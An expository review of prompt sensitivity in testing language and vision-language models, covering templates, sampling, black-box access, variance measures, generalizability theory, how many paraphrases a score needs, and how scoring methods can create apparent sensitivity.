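# Prompt sensitivity in language and vision-language models, and standardized prompt suites for testing them from outside

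## Prompts, scores and what an outside tester can see

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model's answers to change when someone rewords a question without changing what it asks. It matters mostly because it can affect test scores. A tester sends a model a list of questions and reports the percentage it answers correctly, which readers take as a fact about the model. If an equivalent phrasing would have produced a different percentage, the score partly reflects the tester's choice of wording.

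A large language model takes in text and produces text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A vision-language model also accepts images, which an encoder usually turns into tokens in the same sequence as the text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for its most capable model, lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output.

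### From a question to a score

Testers build a test from items. An item might consist of a photograph of a table with a mug to the left of a book, the question "Where is the mug in relation to the book?" and four options: A, left; B, right; C, above; D, below.

Before sending an item to a model, a tester inserts it into a template, the fixed wording and layout used for every item. A template might contain the word "Question:", then the question, then the lettered options on separate lines, then "Answer with a single letter." Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, writes a template as a function $\mathcal{T}: (X, Y) \mapsto (x, y)$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the raw input and its label, and $x$ and $y$ are the instruction and the expected response. One item can therefore produce any number of prompts, depending on how many templates the tester applies.

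Many services also accept a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. For multiple-choice items, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta that rewords the questions of existing benchmarks, used a system prompt that allowed any amount of reasoning but required the final letter inside an answer tag.

Then comes sampling. The model assigns each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the sampling step usually turns the scores into probabilities by

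$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If the letter A scores two units above the letter B, A comes out about 7 times as often as B at temperature 1, and about 55 times as often at temperature 0.5. As $T$ approaches zero the top-scoring token wins nearly every time.

Testers used to set the temperature to zero and treat the output as fixed, but they can no longer do this on many current models. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, which is always the case on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on its Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models. Romanou and colleagues ran the older Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, but a team repeating their experiment on these newer models would have to accept whatever randomness the provider has chosen.

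The model's reply is a string of text, so a small program has to extract the answer before it can be scored. If the program looks for a letter inside an answer tag and the model writes "The mug is on the left", the program finds nothing, and the tester must decide whether to treat that as an error or as missing data. In their main tests, Romanou and colleagues counted only what was inside the tag. In a separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning, they dropped every question where extraction failed. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give different scores for the same replies.

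Accuracy is the share of items that this procedure marks correct, so it depends on the items, template, system prompt, temperature and extraction rule as well as on the model.

### One item in four wordings

Here is the mug question again, with the photograph and the lettered options unchanged each time.

1. Where is the mug in relation to the book?
2. Relative to the book, what is the position of the mug?
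3. where is teh mug in relation to the book
4. Where is the book in relation to the mug?

The first three prompts have the same correct answer, A. The second differs from the first in word order and grammatical subject. The third has a typing error and lacks a capital letter and question mark. A competent person would treat all three alike. The fourth uses the same nine words as the first, but its correct answer is B.

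A meaning-preserving variation is a change to a prompt that leaves the correct answer, and the information needed to reach it, unchanged. The first three wordings differ only in this way, but the fourth changes the task. If a tester mistook the fourth for a paraphrase and kept A as the correct answer, a model that answered all four correctly would look unstable.

Altered prompts therefore have to be checked. Romanou and colleagues use nearly the same criterion: the expected answer must stay the same and no necessary information may be lost. They tested it on the four kinds of change most likely to violate it (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words). An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text meets some standard, examined 2,400 altered questions and found five failures, about 0.2%. In all five, the change damaged a word that carried the logic, for instance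 by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" or "to" that related two quantities. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, with raw agreement of 0.892 among themselves and 0.940 with the judge, so even experts do not always agree on whether the meaning survived.

"Small" is even less precise. The default typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives each word a one-in-two chance of an error, which makes the text much messier than the third wording above. The size of a change also depends on where one measures it. Romanou and colleagues point out that a change a human reader barely notices can make the software split the sentence into quite different tokens. They still treat two prompts as the same if they have the same expected answer, because a user would expect the same answer to both and has no reason to care about tokens. That seems right for testing from outside.

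The answer-based criterion admits some odd cases. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The pairs stayed the same, but the instruction was either neutral or drew attention to support, contradiction or missing information. The correct labels never changed and nothing was removed from the input, so all four versions count as meaning-preserving under the criterion. But an instruction to look for contradictions suggests an answer. Kim and colleagues argue that such prompts change what kind of task the input presents, and that the direction of the resulting shift matters as much as its size. *Brittlebench* itself includes personas and emotional phrases among its harmless changes, alongside typos and extra spaces. Pooling these into one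 figure mixes a model's response to noise with its response to something closer to an instruction.

The criterion also works only when a correct answer exists. A question about a model's expressed values has none, so whether two wordings of it have the "same meaning" depends on human judgement alone.

### What else can make answers differ

A model may give two different answers when it is sent the first wording twice. A tester has to account for this run-to-run variation before making any claim about the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers the mug question correctly 85% of the time under both the first and second wordings, so rewording has no effect on its accuracy. A tester who sends each wording once will still get one right answer and one wrong answer about a quarter of the time, since 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255.

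Strictly defined, prompt sensitivity is therefore the change caused by varying a prompt without altering its meaning, beyond the change that comes from repeating the same prompt. Some published descriptions omit the comparison with repetition. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), for example, describes it only as sensitivity to minor changes of wording, template or spelling that keep the meaning. Some experiments omit the comparison too. Romanou and colleagues sent each prompt once, so, as they acknowledge, their estimate of the prompt effect includes any run-to-run variation and is an upper bound. They assume this variation is negligible when output is close to deterministic. That may hold, but Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0.

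An attacker, by contrast, picks a prompt because it makes the model fail, and may try thousands before finding one. The same typo could appear in an attack and in a sensitivity test, but it would have been chosen differently. A tester who chooses the typos in advance learns how the model handles ordinary errors, while one who tries every typo and reports the worst result learns how badly the model can do when someone is looking for failures. The literature does not always distinguish the two. In a review of earlier work, Sadrieh describes PromptBench, a well-known test set, as using adversarial perturbations to simulate user errors.

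Prompt engineering searches for the wording that works best. In *TP-Eval*, Xie, Li and colleagues customise prompts for each vision-language model they test, because a badly chosen prompt can hide what a model is able to do. This is a fair way to measure a model's best performance, but a poor guide to how the model behaves for people who have not tuned their questions. It also makes the comparison between two models depend on how well the search went for each. The best wording can also vary from one example to another. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all examples.

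### Black-box access

Most people who test a commercial model have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, activations or training data. Weights are the numbers set by training, and activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which lets the tester see the weights and activations and train the model further, and with a range of grey-box arrangements in between. It treats information about how a system was developed as a separate kind of access, called "outside-the-box". According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations are black-box.

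An outside tester receives the text of the answer and sometimes a view of the reasoning that preceded it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts such reasoning text as compatible with black-box access. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering, but the text of this reasoning comes back empty by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, a tester can ask for a summary of the reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

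Providers usually hide token probabilities as well, and Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box. When a model answers "A", a tester without these probabilities has to send the prompt many times to tell whether the model gave that letter a probability of 51% or 99%, which a single call would otherwise show. Providers have a reason to withhold them, since outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

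*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes knowledge of the provider's active system prompts as grey-box access, which an outside investigator normally doesn't have. Someone who tests a model through a consumer chat service may therefore be measuring the model together with instructions that the provider wrote and can change. Safety classifiers, which are separate programs, can also block a request. Claude Opus 5.5 marks a declined request as a refusal and names the policy area, so a tester can at least count refusals separately from wrong answers. Other things may change over time, including the model behind a given name.

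Outside evaluators are also short of time and requests. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. They also report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Testing one question with ten wordings and ten repeats of each takes a hundred calls, so a thorough test of prompt sensitivity leaves less time and fewer requests for an evaluator's other tests.

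### Prompt suites and pathway tests

A prompt suite is a published collection of items, wordings, settings and scoring rules that different teams can run in the same way. An ordinary benchmark often specifies only the items. The Decoder reported that the research group Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that they differed in both prompt wording and temperature. *Brittlebench* partly fills this gap with code that builds on a widely used testing program and applies the same set of rewordings to any text benchmark the program supports.

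Rewording a question shows whether the answer changes, but not what the answer depended on. The model might have got the mug question right by using the photograph, or because "left" is a common answer to questions of that form. The phrase "pathway-oriented test" appears to have no settled definition in research on these models. Here, a pathway test means a black-box test that changes one source of information in the input and infers from the result whether the answer depended on it. The simplest one removes the picture. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on questions much like the one about the mug. They found that the model needed the image to answer questions about spatial relations. Without it, accuracy on simple drawings of coloured shapes fell from 100% to 25%, which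 is what guessing among four directions would give, and accuracy on photographs fell from 85.1% to 26.4%.

Salazar and colleagues use "pathway" more narrowly, for the route that visual information takes through the model's layers. Tracing that route requires access to the activations, so a test from outside can establish that the picture affected the output but not how the information travelled.

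### When two teams disagree

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported 65% accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. Epoch AI suspected the evaluation settings but could not identify the cause, because evaluators often do not report the prompt and temperature they used.

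When Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, however, most agreed closely. Still, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that differences in setup and in access to the model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were at least for the same named model. More often, two teams test different models with different prompts and report different behaviour, which leaves it unclear whether the difference comes from the models or the prompts.

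## Statistical theory: how many wordings, items and repeats a score needs

When two teams report different scores from different prompts, chance may explain some or all of the difference. Each score is based on a sample of the possible items, one of many suitable wordings, and usually a single run of each prompt. A second sample would give a somewhat different score, and statistical theory can estimate how different.

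Let $Y_{ijr}$ equal 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under wording $j$ on run $r$, and 0 otherwise. There are $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each prompt. The score under wording $j$, $\bar Y_j$, is the average over items and runs, and $\bar Y$ is the average over items, wordings and runs.

### Measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure is the spread, the best score minus the worst:

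$$\text{spread} = \max_j \bar Y_j - \min_j \bar Y_j .$$

The spread between the highest and lowest scores is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because it grows with the number of wordings tried. If scores under different wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 3.4 points with two wordings, 9.2 with ten and 15 with a hundred. Romanou and colleagues report the spread and the largest drop from the original wording, which also tends to grow with the number of wordings.

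The standard deviation across prompts does not have this problem:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{j}(\bar Y_j - \bar Y)^2}.$$

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, report the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, for five models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The variance was 0.0031 for DeepSeek-V3, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and 0.0002 for Llama-3.3-70B, equivalent to 1.4 points. Both are older models, but the contrast shows that one general figure for the effect of wording would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

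Many readers care less about a score than about which model comes out ahead. For that, a tester ranks the models under each wording and computes Spearman's correlation between the rankings. With $M$ models, and $d_m$ as the difference between model $m$'s ranks under wordings $j$ and $k$,

$$\rho_{jk} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{2}{V(V-1)}\sum_{j<k}\rho_{jk}.$$

The mean $\bar\rho$ measures rank stability, but it can stay high even when a new wording changes which model comes first. If the top two of five models swap places and the other three keep theirs, the correlation is still 0.9. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) documents the same problem in rankings of prompts. Even with 200 test examples, the prompt that won most often typically came first in no more than 60% of the evaluation conditions.

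Averages can also hide changes on individual items. Imagine a model that gets items 1 to 350 of a 500-item test right under one wording, and items 151 to 500 right under another. It scores 70% both times, so the spread is zero, yet 300 results have flipped. Per-item agreement catches this. If $a_{ij}$ is the model's answer to item $i$ under wording $j$,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{2}{V(V-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a_{ik}],$$

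where the last term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A tester can apply the formula to the answers themselves or to whether they were right. The choice matters when a model moves from one wrong option to another, which counts as a change only under the first version.

The last measure is the share of variance due to prompts. With one run per prompt, the variance of the results splits into two parts:

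$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{item}]) + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\text{item})].$$

The first part is large when some items are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard, and the second is large when the result on the same item changes with the wording. Romanou and colleagues define "brittleness" as the second part divided by the total.

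Suppose a model gets 60% of items right under every wording, 20% wrong under every wording, and the remaining 20% right under half of them. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the last group contributes to the second part of the variance, which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The prompt share is therefore 0.05/0.21, or about 24%. With many wordings, the second part equals $(1-A)/2$, where $A$ measures agreement on whether an answer is right. Here $A$ is 0.9, which again gives 0.05.

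A prompt share of 24% does not determine whether the score changes with the wording. The changes on unstable items could cancel out, leaving the score at exactly 70% under every wording. The same model can therefore have a large prompt share of variance and a tiny standard deviation across prompts.

### Why one run per prompt gives an upper bound

Let $p_{ij}$ be the model's chance of answering item $i$ correctly under wording $j$. The second part of the variance then splits again:

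$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\text{item})] = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(p_{ij}\mid\text{item})] + \mathbb{E}[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})].$$

The first term on the right is prompt sensitivity, and the second is run-to-run variation. For the model that gets the mug question right 85% of the time under every wording, the first term is zero and the second is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. With one run per prompt, a tester can measure only the sum of the two terms. Neither term can be negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the effect of wording.

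Two runs per prompt are enough to separate run-to-run variance from variance due to wording, on average over a large test. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability $2p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, so half the observed disagreement rate estimates the run-to-run variance. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the variance due to wording.

Each repeat must be a new model run. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine LLM judges score the same answers three times each, and 99.8% of the repeats were initially byte-identical because the service relaying requests to the models was returning stored replies. Anand noticed only because the logs included an identifier for each response. A tester who missed this would have concluded that run-to-run variation was zero and attributed all the remaining variation to other causes.

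### What more items can and cannot fix

Testers who want a more precise score usually add items. An invented example shows how far this goes. Average accuracy is 70%, the standard deviation between wordings is $\sigma_W = 3$ points, and the test has 500 items, each asked once. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the average over all items and wordings of interest, is approximately

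$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{V}}.$$

With one wording, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.00042 + 0.0009}$, or about 3.6 points. Raising the number of items to 5,000 shrinks the first term to 0.000042 but doesn't change the second, so the standard error falls only to about 3.1 points. All the items share one wording, so if that wording suits the model, it inflates the score however many items there are.

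The tester can instead vary the wording, which requires no extra calls. They write ten versions and randomly assign each of the original 500 items to one of them, with 50 items per wording. This reduces the second term to 0.00009 and the standard error to about 2.3 points.

| Design | Calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one wording | 500 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 items, one wording | 5,000 | 3.1 |
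| 500 items, each given one of ten wordings | 500 | 2.3 |
| 500 items, each asked in all ten wordings | 5,000 | 2.0 |

The last row uses the model from the earlier example, in which 20% of items are unstable. Asking every item in every wording takes ten times as many queries and makes the average only slightly more precise, but it allows a good comparison between wordings. When each item is asked in only one wording, each wording has only 50 items, so its score has a standard error of about 6.5 points, far too large to show which wordings cause trouble. A tester who needs both an average and a comparison between wordings could run every item in every wording on a small pilot, then assign wordings at random in the main test.

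Error bars that ignore wording also become more misleading as a test grows. In the example, a tester who counts only the items would report a 95% interval of plus or minus 4 points, which would contain the true average about 73% of the time. With 5,000 items, the interval would be much narrower and contain the true average only about 32% of the time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. He replaced the voters with an LLM judge and built intervals from one judge and one wording of its instructions. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons per model but fell to 78% with 2,000.

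The usual statistical advice is sound, but it covers only items, the first term under the square root. Anand credits Miller's 2024 paper on adding error bars to evaluations with making the case for reporting uncertainty and providing the method for items.

### Generalizability theory

Real tests have more than two sources of error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in a 1972 book, handles any number of them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial, applies the theory to language models that grade writing. Its ratings are simulated, so they illustrate the method but don't describe any real model.

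The researcher first names the object of measurement, which is what the scores should distinguish. In the tutorial, the objects are 120 written requests, each from a learner of English asking a professor for more time on an assignment. Models rate each request's appropriateness from 0 to 5. The researcher then names the facets, the conditions that could acceptably have been different. Here they are the wording of the grading instructions, the model that grades, and the run. Three models rate every request five times under each of four wordings, which makes 7,200 ratings.

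A statistical model then treats each rating as a sum of effects:

$$X_{pqmr} = \mu + \underbrace{u_p + u_q + u_m}_{\text{single effects}} + \underbrace{u_{pq} + u_{pm} + u_{qm} + u_{pqm}}_{\text{combinations}} + e_{pqmr}.$$

Here $p$ is the request, $q$ the prompt, $m$ the model, $r$ the run and $\mu$ the overall average. $u_q$ is the effect of a prompt that makes all ratings higher or lower. $u_{pq}$ is the effect of a prompt that raises ratings for some requests relative to others, and $e_{pqmr}$ contains run-to-run variation and anything left unexplained. The variance of each effect is called a variance component, and estimating these components is called a G-study.

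How much a component matters depends on the use of the scores. A prompt that lowers every rating by half a point does no harm to a ranking, but it can push requests below a pass mark. The theory therefore defines two kinds of error. Relative error contains only the effects that can change the order:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_q n_m n_r}.$$

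Absolute error adds the effects that move all scores together:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_q}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n_q n_m}.$$

Here $n_q$, $n_m$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of prompts, models and runs the researcher plans to average over. Dividing the variance of the object of measurement by the sum of that variance and the error variance gives a coefficient between 0 and 1. This is the generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2 = \sigma^2_p/[\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2(\delta)]$, if the error is relative, and the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, if it is absolute.

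The final step, the D-study, puts different values of $n_q$, $n_m$ and $n_r$ into these formulas to find a design that is good enough. No new data are necessary. Kishore's components give these projections:

| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per request | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
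| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Four calls spread over two prompts and two models work much better than five repeats of one prompt on one model. Agreement between repeats is also falsely reassuring, because any quirk of the prompt or model reappears in every run and so goes undetected. When Kishore checked agreement between runs of the same prompt and model, the usual index was between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would accept as excellent.

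Ratings with high coefficients can also be wrong. Kishore built a preference for longer requests into the simulated models. Averaging over prompts and models did not remove it, because all the models shared it, and it raised $E\rho^2$ by making the requests look more different from one another. The preference showed up only when the models' ratings were compared with human ratings and length was taken into account.

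For a benchmark, the object of measurement is usually the model being tested. Anand sets up the theory this way for tests with LLM judges and derives a limit. With a single judge, as the number of items grows without end,

$$E\rho^2 \to \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}},$$

where $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between the systems under test and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ measures how far judges favour different systems. The same algebra holds with one wording in place of one judge. If some wordings favour some models, a ranking based on one wording has a ceiling on its reliability that no number of items can raise.

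The height of such a ceiling depends on which alternatives the tester would have accepted. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand found a ceiling of 0.600 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 with six current judges. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of giving marks out of five, the ceiling was 0.986, which is almost no limit.

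Anand also converts relative error into the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can reliably detect, about $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$. On the benchmarks in the study, this difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a five-point scale. The median of 60 improvements sampled from published papers was 0.28.

### When the prompt share is small

Some variance studies find that prompts hardly matter. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate teaching quality from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and divided the squared error among models, prompts, rubric items and transcripts. The prompt accounted for a median of 2% of the variance, the model for 7%, and the combination of model, rubric item and transcript for 19%.

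Hardy and Kim conclude that choosing a different prompt is unlikely to fix the ratings, but their data support a weaker claim. The 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%, because three prompts give only a very rough estimate of a variance. Kishore's simulated data have the same weakness with four prompts, and the tutorial recommends six to ten. The 2% also leaves out interactions. The combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for another 14%, so the prompt did change ratings, but in different directions for different models and lessons. The three prompts were a basic instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a version with extra rubric details. These differ in more than wording, so the study provides little evidence about paraphrases.

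Messing's analysis of MMLU is closer to a test of rewording. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, while all the terms involving prompts together made up 2.7%.

The apparent conflict with the finding by Romanou and colleagues that rewording can account for up to half of a model's performance variance arises because the two percentages are shares of different variances. Romanou and colleagues analyze the variance of individual right-or-wrong results, while Messing analyzes the variance of an average over 200 questions and four wordings, where changes on individual items largely cancel out. In the invented example, the 3-point wording effect is 0.4% of the variance of a single result, 68% of the variance of a score from 500 items and one wording, and 96% with 5,000 items. To interpret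 a prompt share, a reader needs to know which variance it is a share of and how many items and wordings went into the average.

Messing's figures also show how to allocate a limited number of calls. Because items were the largest source of variation, the best plan was to add questions first and vary the wording only once the available questions had run out. With larger numbers of calls, this plan had roughly half the error of asking every question once in a single wording. Asking each question three times in the same wording was the worst of the three plans, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best.

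### How many wordings are enough

Lior and colleagues turn the problem into a target that a tester can set in advance. An evaluation is reliable, by their definition, if the mean and the variance over the sampled wordings are both likely to be close to their values over all meaning-preserving wordings:

$$P\big(|\mu_i(\text{sample}) - \mu_i(\text{all wordings})| > \epsilon\big) < \delta.$$

They suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which for accuracy means within one point at least 90% of the time.

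In their recipe, the tester first sets $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, defines the set of acceptable wordings, and runs one cheap reference model on many of them (100 in their experiments). The tester then repeatedly draws smaller subsets from those 100 to find how many wordings it takes to come within the margin. Finally, the tester runs every model on that many wordings and reports the whole distribution of scores.

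If scores under different wordings follow a bell curve, it takes roughly $(1.645\,\sigma_W)^2$ wordings, with $\sigma_W$ in points, to bring the mean within one point of its true value 90% of the time. That is 25 wordings for the 3-point effect in the invented example, 6 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU and 84 for DeepSeek-V3. With a range this wide, a universal rule such as "use ten paraphrases" is hard to defend. The choice of reference model also matters, because an estimate from a stable model could be far too low for an unstable one. Lior and colleagues found that the small Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper bound for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but those two models come from the same family.

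The recipe also can't show that 100 wordings are too few. It treats the full set of 100 as the truth, so a subset containing all of them matches perfectly by construction.

These calculations assume that the wordings are independent draws, which is doubtful if one language model wrote them all in the same style. Llewellyn and Gray argue in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that test prompts often aren't independent, and they correct for this by grouping similar ones. If the effects of ten paraphrases have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they reduce wording error only about as much as 1.8 independent ones would.

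### Fixed and sampled prompts

So far this section has treated the wordings as a sample from a larger set, but a tester can also treat the chosen wordings as the whole test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for items. They separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

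The same holds for wordings. Suppose the 3-point wording effect consists of 2.8 points that all models share, because some wordings are clearer, and 1 point that is specific to each model. If two teams test two models with different wordings, the wording adds an error of about 4.2 points to the difference between the scores. If both use the same wording, the shared part cancels and the error falls to 1.4 points. Averaging over the same ten wordings reduces it to less than half a point.

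If the researcher treats the wordings as fixed, even that remainder no longer counts as error. The claim is then only that one model beats the other on this suite, so the suite's particular effects on each model are part of what it measures. In Kishore's example, treating the three grading models as fixed raises $E\rho^2$ from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same data, only because the claim is narrower.

A fixed suite is therefore very good for comparing models, and it keeps developers from choosing the wording that scores best. With a 3-point standard deviation between wordings, a developer who tries ten and publishes the best score gains about 4.6 points on average. But a fixed-suite result doesn't show that the winner would still win under other wordings. To show that, the tester has to add the model-specific part of the wording variance, divided by the number of wordings, back into the error.

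Confusing the two claims can make a leaderboard's rankings look more certain than they are. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, publishes intervals that include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing found that these intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When he added the variation between harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

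### Choosing the target set

These formulas don't determine which wordings to include. The value of $\sigma_W$ depends on the target set of wordings someone chooses, and that choice can matter more than everything else. Messing wrote five wordings for MMLU but excluded the fifth because it changed the answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until they were cut off. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the prompt-related share of the variance would have been 70% instead of 2.7%.

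Messing's exclusion follows from a rule that acceptable wordings must share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Kishore also keeps the rubric fixed, but says testers should vary the output format. Lior and colleagues vary the instructions, the labels on the answer options and the white space, and would also allow changes of output format. Each choice is defensible. A developer who controls the format of every request doesn't need to vary it, but someone who wants to know how a model copes with whatever people send it probably does. However, two teams' standard deviations across prompts can't be compared unless both teams say what they allowed to vary.

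The tester must also decide how much each wording counts. Lior and colleagues weight all wordings equally, which is convenient but unlikely to match how people write. Suppose a model scores 72% on cleanly typed questions and 64% on questions full of typing errors. With equal weights, its overall score is 68%. If only one user in ten makes that many errors, weighting the two scores by how common each kind of user is gives about 71%.

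## Rewording experiments on language models, and the dispute over scoring

A rewording experiment changes the wording of the prompt, keeps the questions and answer key the same, and compares the scores. Any difference between two scores must then come from the wording, from run-to-run variation or from the way the tester marked the replies. Researchers disagree mostly about how much of the difference comes from the marking.

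In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which changes only the separators, capitalization and spacing in a prompt. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats that mean the same thing, according to Sadrieh's review of this work. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions instead, evaluating more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

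Evidence on whether larger models are more stable was mixed. Sadrieh reports that Cao and colleagues (2024) found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and slightly more variation across prompts than for the 7B version. *ProSA* (Zhuo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's responses to a single item varied across equivalent prompts. According to Alkaeed's summary in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), larger models were somewhat more robust, and models were also steadier when they were more confident or had worked examples in the prompt. *ProSA* had less evidence from open-ended tasks, because the cost of commercial models limited the team to three prompt variants on two chat benchmarks.

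### How scoring can create sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which GPT-4o helped to write.

Testers of open models often don't let the model reply to a multiple-choice question at all. They compute the probability that the model gives each listed answer as a continuation of the prompt, and count the most probable one as its choice:

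$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \log P(\text{answer}_k \mid \text{prompt}).$$

This method, log-likelihood scoring, works well when a bare answer would naturally come next, as after "Answer:". But the instruction in one of the 12 templates is to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so every bare letter is an unlikely continuation. The letter with the largest of four tiny probabilities may then have little to do with the answer the model would have given.

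The effect was extreme for Gemma-2-9B, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among the four options would give 0.25. Hua and colleagues then had the model write out its replies and used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to compare each one with the correct answer. The average accuracy rose to 0.90 and the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Gemma-2 could evidently answer most of the questions under all the templates, including those where log-likelihood scoring put it at chance.

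(The paper also gives the range of the judged scores as 0.17, which can't be right. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can span at most about 0.025. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

Scoring by text matching can go wrong in a similar way. NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, is usually scored by how many words the reply shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", it gets half marks. A template that elicits digits will therefore score better than one that elicits words, even though the two answers mean the same thing.

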